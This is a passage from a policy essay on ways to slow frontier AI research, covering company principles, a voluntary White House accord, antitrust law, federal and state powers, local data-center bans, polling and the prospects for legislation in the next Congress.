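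On November 30, a few hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and Greg Brockman added two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, since by Parekh's account OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September. But OpenAI does not name anyone to set or enforce the limits, so another company could ignore them.

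### Voluntary agreements and antitrust law

Companies could also agree on a pace among themselves. On September 3, five lead sponsors of the frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California asked them to do so immediately. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate jointly and outsiders could verify. The companies would choose between caps, waiting periods and other methods. The sponsors expect AI to advance faster than governments can act, but they don't regard the framework as a substitute for legislation.

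At the end of September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the meeting and describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and outside audits, and scrutiny by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). A company could meet all these commitments and still develop its next model as fast as before. But audits might get companies used to outside inspection, which any later limit would require.

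A joint promise to slow down would be legally riskier than the accord. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to delay better products looks like one. Good intentions may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding because price competition might lead to unsafe buildings.

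AI companies could reply that a research cap gives today's customers more computing time, possibly at lower prices. But the cap would also weaken competition to invent better models, and a court might decide that this harm outweighs the benefit. OpenAI asks for "legal certainty" so that developers can share information about threats, tests and incidents. Sharing test results is much easier to defend than agreeing not to train stronger models before a set date.

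Companies have safer ways to slow down. A company may decide to do so on its own, as Anthropic did when it delayed a training run. If a statute orders every company to wait, obeying it is not a conspiracy. Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defense, already protects some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. Federal officials used this provision to coordinate pandemic medical supplies in 2020. An administration that wanted an agreement on pacing might try it, but the present one has shown no wish to.

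### Does the government already have the power?

The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could require American companies to pace AI now, "with essentially no further preparation". One commenter on its proposals replied that no existing statute mentions training runs or compute allocation, so an agency would have to stretch an older law to cover them.

One candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets presidents restrict dealings with foreigners during a national emergency. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize peacetime tariffs, and the reader infers that judges would also reject a new use of it against AI companies. The other candidate is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct materials and services to particular uses. The reader objects that Congress wrote this act to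 increase factory production, while pacing would reduce what data centers do.

The objection comes from a blog comment, not a legal authority, but it is serious. It is weaker against a minimum customer share, because directing compute toward customers is closer to the purpose of the Defense Production Act than ordering chips switched off. The government would still have to persuade a court that the order served national defense.

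Export controls worked within hours against Fable 5 in June, but it isn't clear that they let the government tell a company how to divide its chips between research and serving customers. The power officials have used is therefore badly suited to slowing research without interrupting service.

The same reader estimates that even with a suitable statute, an agency usually needs 12 to 24 months to write a rule, which a judge can then suspend. Passing a new law first would bring the total to four to six years. The reader compares this with the AI Futures Project's own forecast that AI will fully automate coding around June 2028. Another commenter answers that Congress can pass a bill within days in an emergency, as it did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Both can be right, but in a crisis Congress tends to pass whatever text is already drafted, so supporters of a careful rule have good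 reason to write it in advance.

State legislatures can act sooner. Amodei intends his principles for them as well as for Congress, and all the leading American companies do business in states that already regulate frontier models. Such a state could add a waiting period to its existing law. The companies might challenge the waiting period in court as a burden on interstate commerce, and Congress could override it. Trump signed an order last year to curtail state AI laws, but Parekh notes that states led by both parties kept passing them.

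### Data-center bans

Many voters have backed a simpler measure, which is to stop data center construction. On November 3, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. Candidates who promised tougher rules on data centers also won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, Parekh reports.

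A ban on construction limits compute for both research and customers. Suppose the company in the earlier example, whose compute doubles every six months, could add no more chips. After a year it would have a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had. If it kept dividing its chips as before, research and customers would each get a quarter of what they would have received. A 15% research-compute cap would reduce research compute by about the same amount but leave most of the chips for customers. Under the construction ban, a company determined to protect its research would take even more compute from its customers.

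Local bans would have a weaker effect because developers can build elsewhere. A ban may delay a project and raise its cost without reducing the country's total compute much. Parekh expects the construction boom to slow but not stop.

The local results make the Institute for Progress's fear of a broad national ban more plausible, though many of these voters may not have been thinking about automated research. A voter worried about water bills may accept a data center that recycles its water, even if all its chips are used to train the next frontier model.

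### Different versions, different allies

Leicht separates pacing from safety legislation because people can support one without the other. Some people want strict safety standards but don't mind how fast companies meet them. Others dislike detailed safety rules but would accept slower progress, because it gives defenders time to react and makes later regulation less necessary. Leicht thinks even enthusiasts for rapid AI progress have a reason to support pacing. They most fear a crackdown close to nationalization, which becomes more likely if AI frightens politicians.

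A shift of compute from research to products has the widest appeal. Zuckerberg has suggested it for Meta, and Leicht reads Sacks's skepticism about self-improving AI as implicit support for it. People who want a halt could support it as a first step. But these supporters would probably split over enforcement, because Sacks wants companies to make the change voluntarily and advocates of a halt don't trust them to. Safety conditions attract Amodei and others who think careful companies should be free to continue, but put off opponents of government approval and researchers who doubt that anyone can judge the risks.

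Public opinion favors slowing AI down in general. Hendrix reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that majorities of both parties thought AI was developing too fast, and that only 8% of adults thought it was developing too slowly.

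The questions were worded differently, so the range from 55% to 77% is weak evidence of whether opinion changed during the year. People who agree that AI is moving too fast also don't necessarily support a particular law. They might be thinking of the next frontier model, a chatbot on a child's phone or layoffs at work. Only concern about frontier models is a reason to slow research while encouraging use. People concerned about chatbots or layoffs might prefer less research and less use.

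### The Congress that sits from January 2027

In September, Basu (2026) called a consensus on federal AI regulation "almost unimaginable this year" in *Washington's AI paralysis*. Since then, Democrats have won both houses of Congress. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill and that some senators want a special committee on AI. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says strong AI legislation is much more likely than before the election.

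Such a bill, like most legislation, would still need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so supporters need either the president's backing or many Republican votes. Amodei's plan doesn't yet have that support. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes its reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

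Outside audits have the best chance of becoming law, because Trump's accord, Amodei's principles and OpenAI's blueprint all include them. The White House was also considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine. Anthropic and OpenAI both support compulsory testing before release, but Sacks does not. A cap on research compute has much less support, since neither company's plan includes one. Casar wants the new Congress to pass a narrower ban on self-improving AI, which would also need the president's signature.

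A serious accident could change this quickly. Leicht expects Congress or the administration to try to slow AI soon, with or without a deal with China, and to use blunt methods if nobody has prepared better ones. Officials might ban the deployment of new models or order companies to use all their compute for outside customers. The two orders might look equally tough to the public, but only the second would stop the research.
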